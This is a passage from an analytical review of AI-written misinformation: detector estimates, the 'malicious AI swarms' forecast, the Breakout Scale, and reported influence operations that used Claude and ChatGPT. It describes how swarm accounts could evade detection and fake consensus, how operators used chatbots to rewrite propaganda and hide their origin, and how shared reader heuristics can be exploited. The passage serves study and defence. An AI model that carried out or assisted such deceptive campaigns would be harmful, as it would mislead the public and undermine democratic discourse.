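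They then tested whether the articles' quality had fallen. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and included 880 participants in the analysis. Each participant rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their claims. The copied ones increased it slightly more, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten articles from each period, all on one subject, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

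A before-and-after comparison of a single site cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The operators might have hired staff or received more money in September, and the slowdown beforehand suggests that they were reorganising. Comparing the site with a similar one that had kept copying would have helped, but the study did not do this. Counting articles also doesn't show how many people read them. DCWeekly may be unusual too, since investigators are more likely to catch an operator who publishes the model's notes.

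The study is a poor test of Musser's calculation in any case, because DCWeekly had been copying its filler articles rather than paying people to write them. Copying an article takes a minute or two, so using a model saved little in wages. Instead, it let the operators change the wording so that it no longer matched the original and add a slant of their choosing. The method was also easy to repeat. Several near-identical sites appeared within months of DCWeekly's exposure, and Anthropic has since found a network of 70 sites, which the next section describes.

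### How much misinformation machines write

One site's output is weak evidence of how common machine-written misinformation is overall. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, looked for it in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that repeat claims professional fact-checkers have examined. They used two detectors, both language models trained to distinguish machine text from human text, and counted a post only if one detector's result was certain and the other's did not exclude machine authorship. The share of posts they flagged rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The share was highest in Polish, at 4.7%, and French, at 4.2%.

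Macko and colleagues had tested the detectors on texts of known origin, and at least 93% of the flagged texts were machine-written. From this they inferred that machines had written or altered at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. The inference does not hold, because machines had written at least half of the test texts. When machine text is rare, even a low rate of false alarms makes a large share of the flags wrong.

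Suppose 500 of 25,000 posts, or 2%, are machine-written. In the test that used social media posts, the detectors caught about 50% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of human-written ones. At those rates, they would flag about 250 of the machine-written posts and about 270 of the human-written ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong.

We can correct for this if we know the error rates. If s is the true share of machine text, then

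share flagged = s × (share of machine text caught) + (1 − s) × (false alarm rate)

With the error rates above, the 1.85% flagged in 2023 implies a true share of about 1.6%. Figures from another test, which had a false alarm rate of 0.25%, imply about 3.1%. A third test had a false alarm rate of 5.8%. That cannot be right for MultiClaim, because the detectors would have flagged far more posts than they did even if people had written all of them. The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which nobody has measured on these posts.

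The increase in the share of flagged posts is more reliable than the share itself. If the detectors made the same errors in both years, false alarms cannot explain why the share doubled, although a change in the mix of languages or platforms might. Some of the flagged posts probably have harmless origins, because people also use language models to translate and polish their writing. In a separate set of news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones, which gives little reason to think that writers of fake articles used AI much more than writers of real ones.

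MultiClaim also contains only posts whose claims fact-checkers chose to examine, usually because the claims were spreading or looked suspicious. Machine-written posts that nobody read would not appear in it, even if there were thousands. The data end in March 2024, and the share may well be higher now.

### The forecast of AI swarms

Some researchers expect automation to reduce the other costs too. In January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a forecast by 22 researchers (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

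Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, compare older networks of automated accounts to a megaphone and a swarm to a social organism. In the town with the reservoir, an older network might post the same sentence about a parasite from 500 accounts, and the platform could find them all by searching for that sentence. A swarm's accounts might first spend months chatting about football and school dinners. Then one would ask whether anybody else's child had been ill, and another would doubt the story before coming to believe it. If residents responded to posts about children and ignored posts about the water company, the rest of the swarm would start writing about children.

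Such a swarm would not need a person to check its drafts, and its accounts might last longer because they would not behave alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry most that it could fake a consensus, since people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. They also warn of mass harassment that looks spontaneous, and of a general loss of trust once users realise how much online conversation may be artificial. They present these harms as conditional, and say that people may limit some of them by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

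The forecast is hard to judge from its own historical example, the IRA's Twitter operation in 2016. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use the case to illustrate limits of human labour that AI could overcome. A swarm might succeed if the IRA failed because its staff wrote too slowly and could not test enough messages. But if the IRA failed because its posts mostly reached a small group of users, more and better posts might reach the same group. A swarm also could not learn much from people's reactions without an existing audience.

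Olejnik objected in 2025, when the forecast was circulating as a draft, that it was a conceptual model with no system design or measurements. According to Macko and colleagues, Simon and colleagues had already made a more general objection, that fears about AI misinformation are overblown because the information ecosystem has natural limits.

Olejnik and the forecast's lead author later co-wrote a more cautious follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). It reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and notes that small models remain untested in real coordinated campaigns. The follow-up concentrates on Africa, where only 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and radio is the most widely used source of news. Most people there would encounter a swarm's claims second-hand, if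 at all, but the online minority includes the journalists and officials whose posts radio programmes pick up.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and models supply translation and volume. *Puppets or partners?* describes one version, "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser's software writes a different message for each volunteer, who posts it from a real, verified account. The software then tracks the response and adjusts the next round of messages. Recruiting volunteers costs more than running bots, but volunteers may reach more people, and regulators may find it harder to object to citizens posting under their own names.

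## Real influence operations and how far they spread

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described influence operations that had used their chatbots. In one, a French advertising agency invented about 70 news sites, and in another, a Russian team tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist. Both companies rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which ranks them by how far their messages have spread beyond their own accounts.

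### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders seldom know what an operation's organisers wanted, so they cannot easily say whether it worked. When the IRA organised two rival protests in Houston in 2016, fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim one and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. The IRA may have wanted a crowd, or it may have wanted violence. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) admits to first considering the rallies a success, and concludes that nobody can judge them without knowing the aim.

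View counts do not reliably show how far an operation spread. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Nimmo objects that this figure leaves out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, does not adjust for fake accounts that inflated the numbers, and does not show how often any one person saw the posts.

Nimmo's scale is based instead on how the message spreads. Investigators look for the insertion point, the community where the operators first posted, and then for breakouts, when people outside the operation carried the message to a new community. The scale has six categories.

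| Category | How far the message has travelled | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose hundreds of accounts got reactions only from each other |
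| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake Iranian website, that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic Party |
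| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the emails came out |

Few operations stay in Category Three for long. A story that spreads on several platforms tends to attract reporters, and their coverage moves the operation into Category Four even if they are writing to expose it. Operations can also move down the scale. Nimmo puts the IRA at the top in late 2016, but by October 2019 it was working on a single platform with little success.

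The categories are ranks, so a Category Four operation may have reached fewer people than a Category Two one. A post read by half a million members of one online community would still be Category One, while a story in a newspaper with 3,000 readers could count as Category Four. A call for violence puts an operation in Category Six no matter how few people see it. Nimmo also says the scale measures potential impact, since a politician may repeat an operation's claim in a debate and lose the argument.

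### Seventy news sites from one advertising agency

Anthropic described nine operations in September 2026. A French agency, LKM Company, ran one of them. It registered the web addresses of its news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran the sites from one system. The agency's aim seems to have been commercial, because its sites took different political sides in different countries.

For example, the agency might start with a real journalist's report on a mining deal. Its software would pass the report to Claude with instructions about the country and the political angle, and Claude would rewrite it for that audience. Every prompt specified the same JSON structure so that other software could extract the headline and text automatically. The prompts also set the length and required three or four links to other articles on the same site, to raise the site's search ranking.

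The agency then signed the article with an invented journalist's name and published it on the site for that country. Each site had a matching X account to post its stories. More than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on them. Most of these accounts were created in June and July 2025, when the sites were new.

This uniformity helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic recognised the coordination.

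The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people, and Anthropic found nobody outside the network spreading them, which makes the operation Category Two. The most popular page covered Congo, the subject of 318 articles, but its popularity is doubtful because fake personas with links to Congo were among the network's first followers.

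Anthropic also placed the Malaysian operation in Category Two. The Istanbul company behind it, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, controlled about a thousand fake X accounts and had used Claude to build a dashboard where users could set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them. Because the operation's own software could inflate view counts, they are not a reliable measure of how many people it reached.

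### A radio station in the Central African Republic

The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic did not need fake followers because the operation had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator chose topics and talking points that favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France, then used Claude to turn them into scripts, briefings, graphics and social media posts. The station broadcast the material daily on 98.9 FM.

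The operator also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude drafted job descriptions, a dismissal procedure with three warnings, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator forged government documents and kept files on opposition politicians.

The operators wanted to reach more than the station's own listeners, so they gave the national broadcaster places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the content. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

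The radio station alone would be weak grounds for that rating. In Nimmo's scheme, an operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media pick up its message, but Wagner founded the station, so it was part of the operation from the start. The local outlets and the deal with the national broadcaster are better grounds. Whatever its rating, the operation was on the air every day in a country long troubled by conflict. Schroeder and colleagues warn that weak regulation and fragile media may make such African states more vulnerable to influence operations.

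### A think tank with borrowed experts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles by the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

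One listed author learned that the site was using her name only when a reporter from Fortune (2026) contacted her, and other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. In a statement, the institute rejected the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

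The Council describes the operators as having used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI found that the chatbot played a smaller part. Operators in Russia used it to write social media posts and comments, mostly to promote the institute, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. One of them also had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. One article mentions Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, and putting a Slavic-language text about Germany's "traffic-light coalition" through translation software would produce that phrase.

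The posts typically drew few views, although the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The operators also tried to reach a more valuable audience. Meta found that they had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic research websites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

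Dark Clark is OpenAI's name for one of two operations that it reported in October 2026. The operation was Russian and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes its most successful hoax, in which the operatives posed as a regional education authority in Peru and got some schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

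The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one of these events, and a Polish outlet followed with its own story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found, because a political figure had responded in public, and rated it Category Five. If a government had imposed the ban, the hoax would have qualified for Category Six.

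The operatives also spread fake audio. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one recording imitated Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, imitated an employee of the state water company warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. OpenAI treats denials and fact-checks as signs that a story has spread. This is reasonable, but officials may also deny a rumour early to stop it, and a denial can spread the rumour to people who had not heard it.

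The operatives also used a fake identity, Mia Clark, to control a research organisation called the Social Research Center. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, which had little to do with Ukraine. Its articles may have served mainly to make the organisation look genuine, like most of the articles on DCWeekly, the fake news site that Wack and colleagues studied.

Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation that OpenAI thought looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors under the false names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. It rated the operation Category Four.

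One of the false journalists posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without prior review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a stronger example of an outlet accepting their work. It published at least 21 articles by four of the false journalists, according to NBC News figures that NPR cites, and has since taken down their author pages.

| Operation | Category | What the model mainly did | Where the audience came from |
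|---|---|---|---|
| French news sites | Two | Wrote and rewrote articles | Almost entirely the operation's own accounts |
| Malaysian platform | Two | Built software and rewrote news | Fake accounts |
| Burke Institute | Low Three | Wrote promotional posts | Telegram channels and social media |
| Central African radio | Four | Wrote scripts, posts and staff documents | A radio station and local news outlets |
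| Bogus Bylines | Four | Polished articles and pitches | About a dozen online outlets |
| Dark Clark | Five | Wrote reports to superiors | Schools, the press and a politician |

### What the AI contributed

People did most of the publicly visible work in Dark Clark. The supposed Mia Clark hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. OpenAI believes the staff did this research in good faith, unaware that their employers were Russian.

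Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports on their activities for their superiors, and OpenAI learned much of what they were doing from these reports. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operatives had wanted a shortcut and that it had helped to get them caught.

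Linvill thinks AI made more difference to the Iranians, who needed English good enough for an editor to publish, and doubts that a similar operation could have managed this easily a few years ago. This is plausible, but it is one expert's opinion, and nobody has compared the acceptance rates of pitches written with and without a model. Iranian operators were inventing journalists before they had ChatGPT. Nimmo describes an earlier operation that used fake reporters to approach real people for interviews.

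OpenAI took a similar view of both October cases, writing that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. According to NPR, the company also compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 Russian operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that had posed as an independent news outlet. The Peruvian hoax relied on an even older method, a forged official letter. Head teachers tend to follow instructions from the education authority, and a well-written email from a stranger would not have had the same effect.

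Much of the other AI work in these operations was also administrative. DiResta cites Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic says more generally that such planning would otherwise need an office full of staff. A small group that can produce a manual, a target list and a set of employment contracts in a week can organise itself better, even if its readers never see any text the model wrote.

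Large-scale writing mattered most to the French network, which had almost no effect outside its own accounts. The case studies in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), and other research it reviews, show that AI has let influence operations produce content faster and on a larger scale. According to the report, researchers had expected AI to make these operations more sophisticated.

### Supply and attention

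Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They wrote that even before language models existed, people had access to far more misinformation than they could read, and most saw little of it. Those who seek it out usually do so because it suits their politics or because they distrust established institutions. The researchers concluded that more supply would make little difference because demand limits how much people consume.

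They also argued that better-written falsehoods would not help much, because crude ones, such as a real photograph with a false caption, already work. They said the same of messages tailored to each reader, because someone still has to get each message in front of the right person, and there is limited evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive.

An operation's total views equal its number of posts multiplied by the average views per post. Automation raises the number of posts, but if the new posts compete with the old ones for the same readers, the average falls. In the extreme case, it falls so far that the total does not change. In the town with the reservoir, members of the Facebook group would not have any more time to read if someone posted forty more versions of the parasite story.

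Most of the 2026 evidence fits this argument. The French network published thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have shared, and the Burke Institute's posts went largely unread. Before October 2026, few of the campaigns OpenAI tracked had rated above Two. The operations that did better used someone else's audience, such as a newspaper's or a school system's. Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect this, because an operator who lacks attention has to get it through someone who already has an audience.

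Bogus Bylines allows a closer comparison because the same operators used the same chatbot in two ways. They generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies. They also placed articles in established outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI concluded that across these campaigns, false stories in established outlets seemed to have reached more people than fake accounts had. The difference may be smaller than the follower count suggests, because only a fraction of an outlet's followers read any one article. Johnson reports that the placed articles also often got few comments or reactions.

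These articles also expose a weakness in the argument about quality. A crude falsehood may satisfy readers who want to believe it, but an editor who receives an unsolicited article from a stranger is probably harder to satisfy. If better English helped the Iranians get past such editors, AI gave them access to an audience they might not otherwise have had, as well as more text.

Some stories also attract attention more easily than others. The Clemson researchers whose work Jackson and Hendrix discuss could measure how much attention the invented stories about Zelenskyy received because the stories contained unusual words. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together, for example, before one story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the company's jewellery. The researchers counted how many posts about Zelenskyy contained the telltale word before and after each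 story appeared. The share rose from almost nothing to an average of 8%.

Such a count includes posts that mock or debunk a story as well as posts by people who believe it. That may not matter if the aim is to change the subject, and Linvill, one of the researchers, adds that politicians may mistake a widely discussed topic for a widely held opinion. But such an operation still has to attract attention.

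Some operations need hardly any attention. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. The impostor could endanger people even if only a few believed it. In another case, someone delivered ghost-written testimony to the United Nations Human Rights Council, where the audience was small but influential. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that seek to go viral but underrates those that build relationships or settle into a community. Anthropic had made the same criticism in April 2025, after finding an operation that relied on long-lived fake personas. The argument about scarce attention has the same gap, because a model can hold hundreds of patient private conversations, which saves the labour these operations require.

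### The limits of company reports

Almost all the evidence about these six operations comes from the companies whose chatbots the operators used. Anthropic can watch operators plan and write their material, which a social media platform cannot, but it acknowledges that it can't see what happens after the material is published. For that, it relies on public sources, other companies' data and outside investigators. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic.

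Each company also sees only its own users. In July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner and its partner organisation, INPACT, reported that Politology, the successor to Wagner's influence business, had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic linked the radio operation to Politology. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark might also belong to Politology, but could not confirm it. Two of the six operations in the table may therefore be the work of one organisation.

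Neither company can see what people do with models on their own computers. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russia is using Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war. The fake news network CopyCop probably left no prompts for any AI developer to read. Operators careful enough to work in private may also be more careful in other ways, and the published cases probably over-represent people who left their plans in a company's logs.

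The companies then choose which cases to publish. They may prefer unusual ones, or ones that reflect well on their investigators, and they sometimes have a stake in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that OpenAI banned for activity related to American debates about AI. The findings may well be correct, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in how those debates turn out, and readers cannot tell how many operations on other subjects it found but did not publish.

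Selection also makes it harder to test whether attention is scarce. Anthropic stopped several operations, including the French one, before they could build an audience. Their low engagement may mean that readers ignored them or only that they had too little time, and a rating made at the time of a ban doesn't show which. The older cases are more informative because Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts without interference from an AI company, and still only its own accounts reacted to its posts.

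The operators' own accounts can also be unreliable. OpenAI learned about many of Dark Clark's activities from reports that the operatives wrote for their superiors, and it found that they sometimes exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian schools had appeared in the press, and *Extra* reported on one event, but the number of other schools that took part is much less certain.

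None of these ratings measures persuasion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. For Dark Clark, that means asking what the Polish politician would have said about Bandera's admirers without the hoax. OpenAI wrote that the hoax drew on existing tensions between Poles and Ukrainians, so the politician might have said much the same thing at another time anyway.

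## Whether readers can recognise machine-written falsehoods

Someone who sees a post from an influence operation can ask whether a machine wrote it and whether it is true. These are separate questions, since a sports site may use a language model to write accurate match reports, and the IRA's staff wrote misleading posts by hand. Many experiments nevertheless merge them by asking people to label each item "real" or "fake". Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that such a test treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation.

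### Discrimination and response bias

A reader who calls every story false will catch every falsehood, so the share of falsehoods caught means little until we also know how many true stories the reader rejects. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study judgements, combines the two. Let H be the share of false items that a reader calls false, and F the share of true items that the same reader calls false. Then

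d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the reader tells false items from true ones. It is zero for someone who calls true and false items false equally often. Response bias, c, is negative when the reader leans towards calling items false and positive when the reader leans towards believing them.

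Suspicion can be mistaken for skill, as two hypothetical residents of the town with the reservoir show. The first calls 70% of false local stories false, but also 45% of true ones, which gives a sensitivity of d′ = 0.52 − (−0.13) = 0.65 and a response bias of c = −0.20. The second has heard a lot about fake news and calls 80% of the false stories false, along with 58% of the true ones, which gives d′ = 0.64 and c = −0.52. The second resident catches more false stories because of greater suspicion, but is no better at telling them from true ones.

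When falsehoods are rare, a more suspicious reader rejects many more true stories for each extra falsehood caught. Suppose one reader rejects 70% of false stories and 45% of true ones, while a more suspicious reader rejects 80% and 58%. If 50 of 1,000 stories are false, the first reader catches 35 of them and rejects about 428 true stories. The second catches 40 but rejects 551 true stories, over 120 more. A test made up mostly of false stories can hide this problem. If 90% of the items were false, the second reader would score 76% and the first about 69%.

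### Experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) compared GPT-2's articles with an original news story and found that people largely could not tell them apart. Model size made little difference. According to Williams and colleagues, the best articles from the largest version scored 6.93 on the study's credibility index, and those from a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.65. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain add that readers could point to grammatical and factual errors in machine-written stories and still conclude they were authentic. Errors are weak evidence that a story is fake, because real newspapers also print them.

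Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked people whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The 220 tweets covered subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and half of each group were false. The analysis covered 697 people, most of them from English-speaking countries.

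Participants did no better than guessing at who had written a tweet. They called 37% of both GPT-3's tweets and the human ones machine-written, so d′, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, is zero. They were much better at judging truth, recognising 92% of the false human tweets and 89% of GPT-3's false ones. That three-point gap is the basis for the claim that GPT-3 disinforms better. But readers also recognised 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of the human ones. Calculated from these averages, d′ for truth is about 2.0 for human tweets and 2.2 for GPT-3's, while c, which measures bias towards one answer, moves from −0.41 to −0.12. Readers therefore told true from false at least as well when GPT-3 was the author, but they were more willing to believe its tweets, whether accurate or false.

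A d′ of 2 is high, probably because the false claims were famous. Most people have made up their minds about a flat Earth before they read a tweet about it, but they haven't about a new story on a local reservoir. The participants seem to have sensed which task was harder. Their average rating of their own ability to recognise disinformation rose from 3.05 out of 5 before the test to 3.49 after it, before they had seen their results. Their confidence in spotting machine text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7.

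### Invented election news

Williams and colleagues, who tested how often 13 models refused to write election falsehoods, also showed the models' writing to 2,340 people in the UK between March and June 2024. Each participant saw texts by one model mixed with an equal number by people, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The texts were news stories, account biographies, posts and replies about either an MP accused of misusing campaign funds or a false change to the date of local elections in London.

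For nine of the 13 models, participants judged more than half of the texts to be human-written. This does not by itself show that they were guessing, because people who call 50% of a model's texts human but 60% of human-written texts have some ability to tell them apart (a d′ of about 0.25). Comparing the rates for model and human texts is therefore more informative. Participants judged texts from two of the nine models to be human more often, on average, than the human texts beside them, with rates of 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

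The more convincing a model was, the more often participants mistook human texts for machine ones (correlation −0.92). Williams and colleagues partly expected this, because people who assume that about half the texts are machine-written will mislabel a human text when they miss a machine one. They also see a hint that machine text could undermine trust in honest human writing.

The models were least convincing on local material. Averaged over all 13 models, participants judged 44% of the texts about London's elections to be human-written, compared with 53% of the left-wing texts about the MP. Varied wording generally helped a text pass as human, since participants saw 15 texts of each kind from the same model and could notice repeated phrases. Someone who sees only one of those posts in a feed can't notice the repetition. Participants' gender and education made no measurable difference.

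We can't tell from this whether anyone would have believed the claims. The researchers told participants in the information sheet that the content was fictional, and had replaced the MP's name with a placeholder, so participants had little to check.

### The JudgeGPT studies

Loth, Kappes and Pahl run JudgeGPT, a website where people rate news fragments on separate sliders for authorship and truth. *Can Humans Tell?*, published by Loth and colleagues in April 2026, analysed 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people about text from six models, including GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight ones. Average authorship ratings for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and no model stood out. A clustering program divided the participants into two groups that differed in response bias (c, as defined above): sceptics, who distrusted nearly everything, and believers, who trusted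 nearly everything.

However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human text. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation, so the study rules out a strong ability to tell the two apart, but not a modest one. The sample was also unrepresentative, with 68% of participants university-educated and 74% European.

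The study also reports that participants tired. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then declined after about 30 as they increasingly defaulted to "fake". *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second paper from the same site, draws on 2,438 judgements by 504 people. Accuracy in judging whether items were true fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy in judging whether a person or a machine wrote them stayed at about 56%.

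This is thin evidence that tired readers judge worse, though they may well do so. With 2,318 judgements, at most 77 people can have rated 30 items, and people who stay that long on a website are probably unusual. According to the April paper, everyone rated at least five fragments, which is impossible with so many participants and so few judgements. Neither paper reports how H and F changed during a session, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from readers getting worse at telling real from fake and how much from a growing tendency to answer "fake". The second paper describes its result as exploratory.

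Other JudgeGPT results have changed from paper to paper. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than any other model's to an earlier group of 154 participants, but it did not in the larger April sample. The April paper found that people familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. In *Interrupting the Chain*, such people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. That would make them like the second resident, though the disagreement between the papers is a reason not to rely on either result.

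### Thirty other studies

No meta-analysis seems to have pooled recent experiments of this kind. The closest work is *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, which Ramos judged too different to combine. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly better than chance, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices. The review covers whether people can recognise AI authorship, not whether they can recognise falsehoods, and many of the texts were restaurant reviews, student essays or personal statements.

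The review probably understates how well readers recognise machine-written text. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers, not the number of judgements they made, so very small studies could hardly show accuracy clearly above chance. In one of them, two people who assess applications for a physical therapy course identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but that result doesn't count as clearly above 50% because there were only two readers.

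### The cues readers use

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 participants to judge whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions from job, dating and Airbnb-style profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither a payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped. But they agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas about how to tell the difference.

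To find those ideas, the researchers measured features of the texts and compared how each feature changed people's judgements with whether it was more common in machine text.

| Feature of the text | What readers tended to conclude | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | More often a machine |
| Repetition | Machine | More often a machine |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | More often a person |
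| Long words and rare word pairs | Machine | More often a person |
| "I" and "my", family topics | Person | No significant difference |

Readers made too little use of the cues that indicated machine writing. Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be machine-written, but readers were only 8% more likely to identify them as such. A simple rule that flagged any profile that enough other people had marked as nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time, more often than the participants were when the researchers asked them directly.

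Mistakes that readers share are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues used participants' answers to select machine-written profiles with the features that people trust. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. An operator in the reservoir town wouldn't need statistics to do this. "My daughter's been ill since Tuesday and nobody at the water company will pick up the phone" is written in the first person, mentions family and uses short words, and a language model can write a hundred variations on it.

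The profiles came from GPT-3 and other models of its time. Newer models rarely write nonsense, so nonsensical text, one of the few useful cues in the study, is probably much less useful now. News articles also offer fewer personal details to misread. Readers still have to guess what machine text looks like, and they don't find out that they guessed wrong unless someone tells them.

### Readers who can tell

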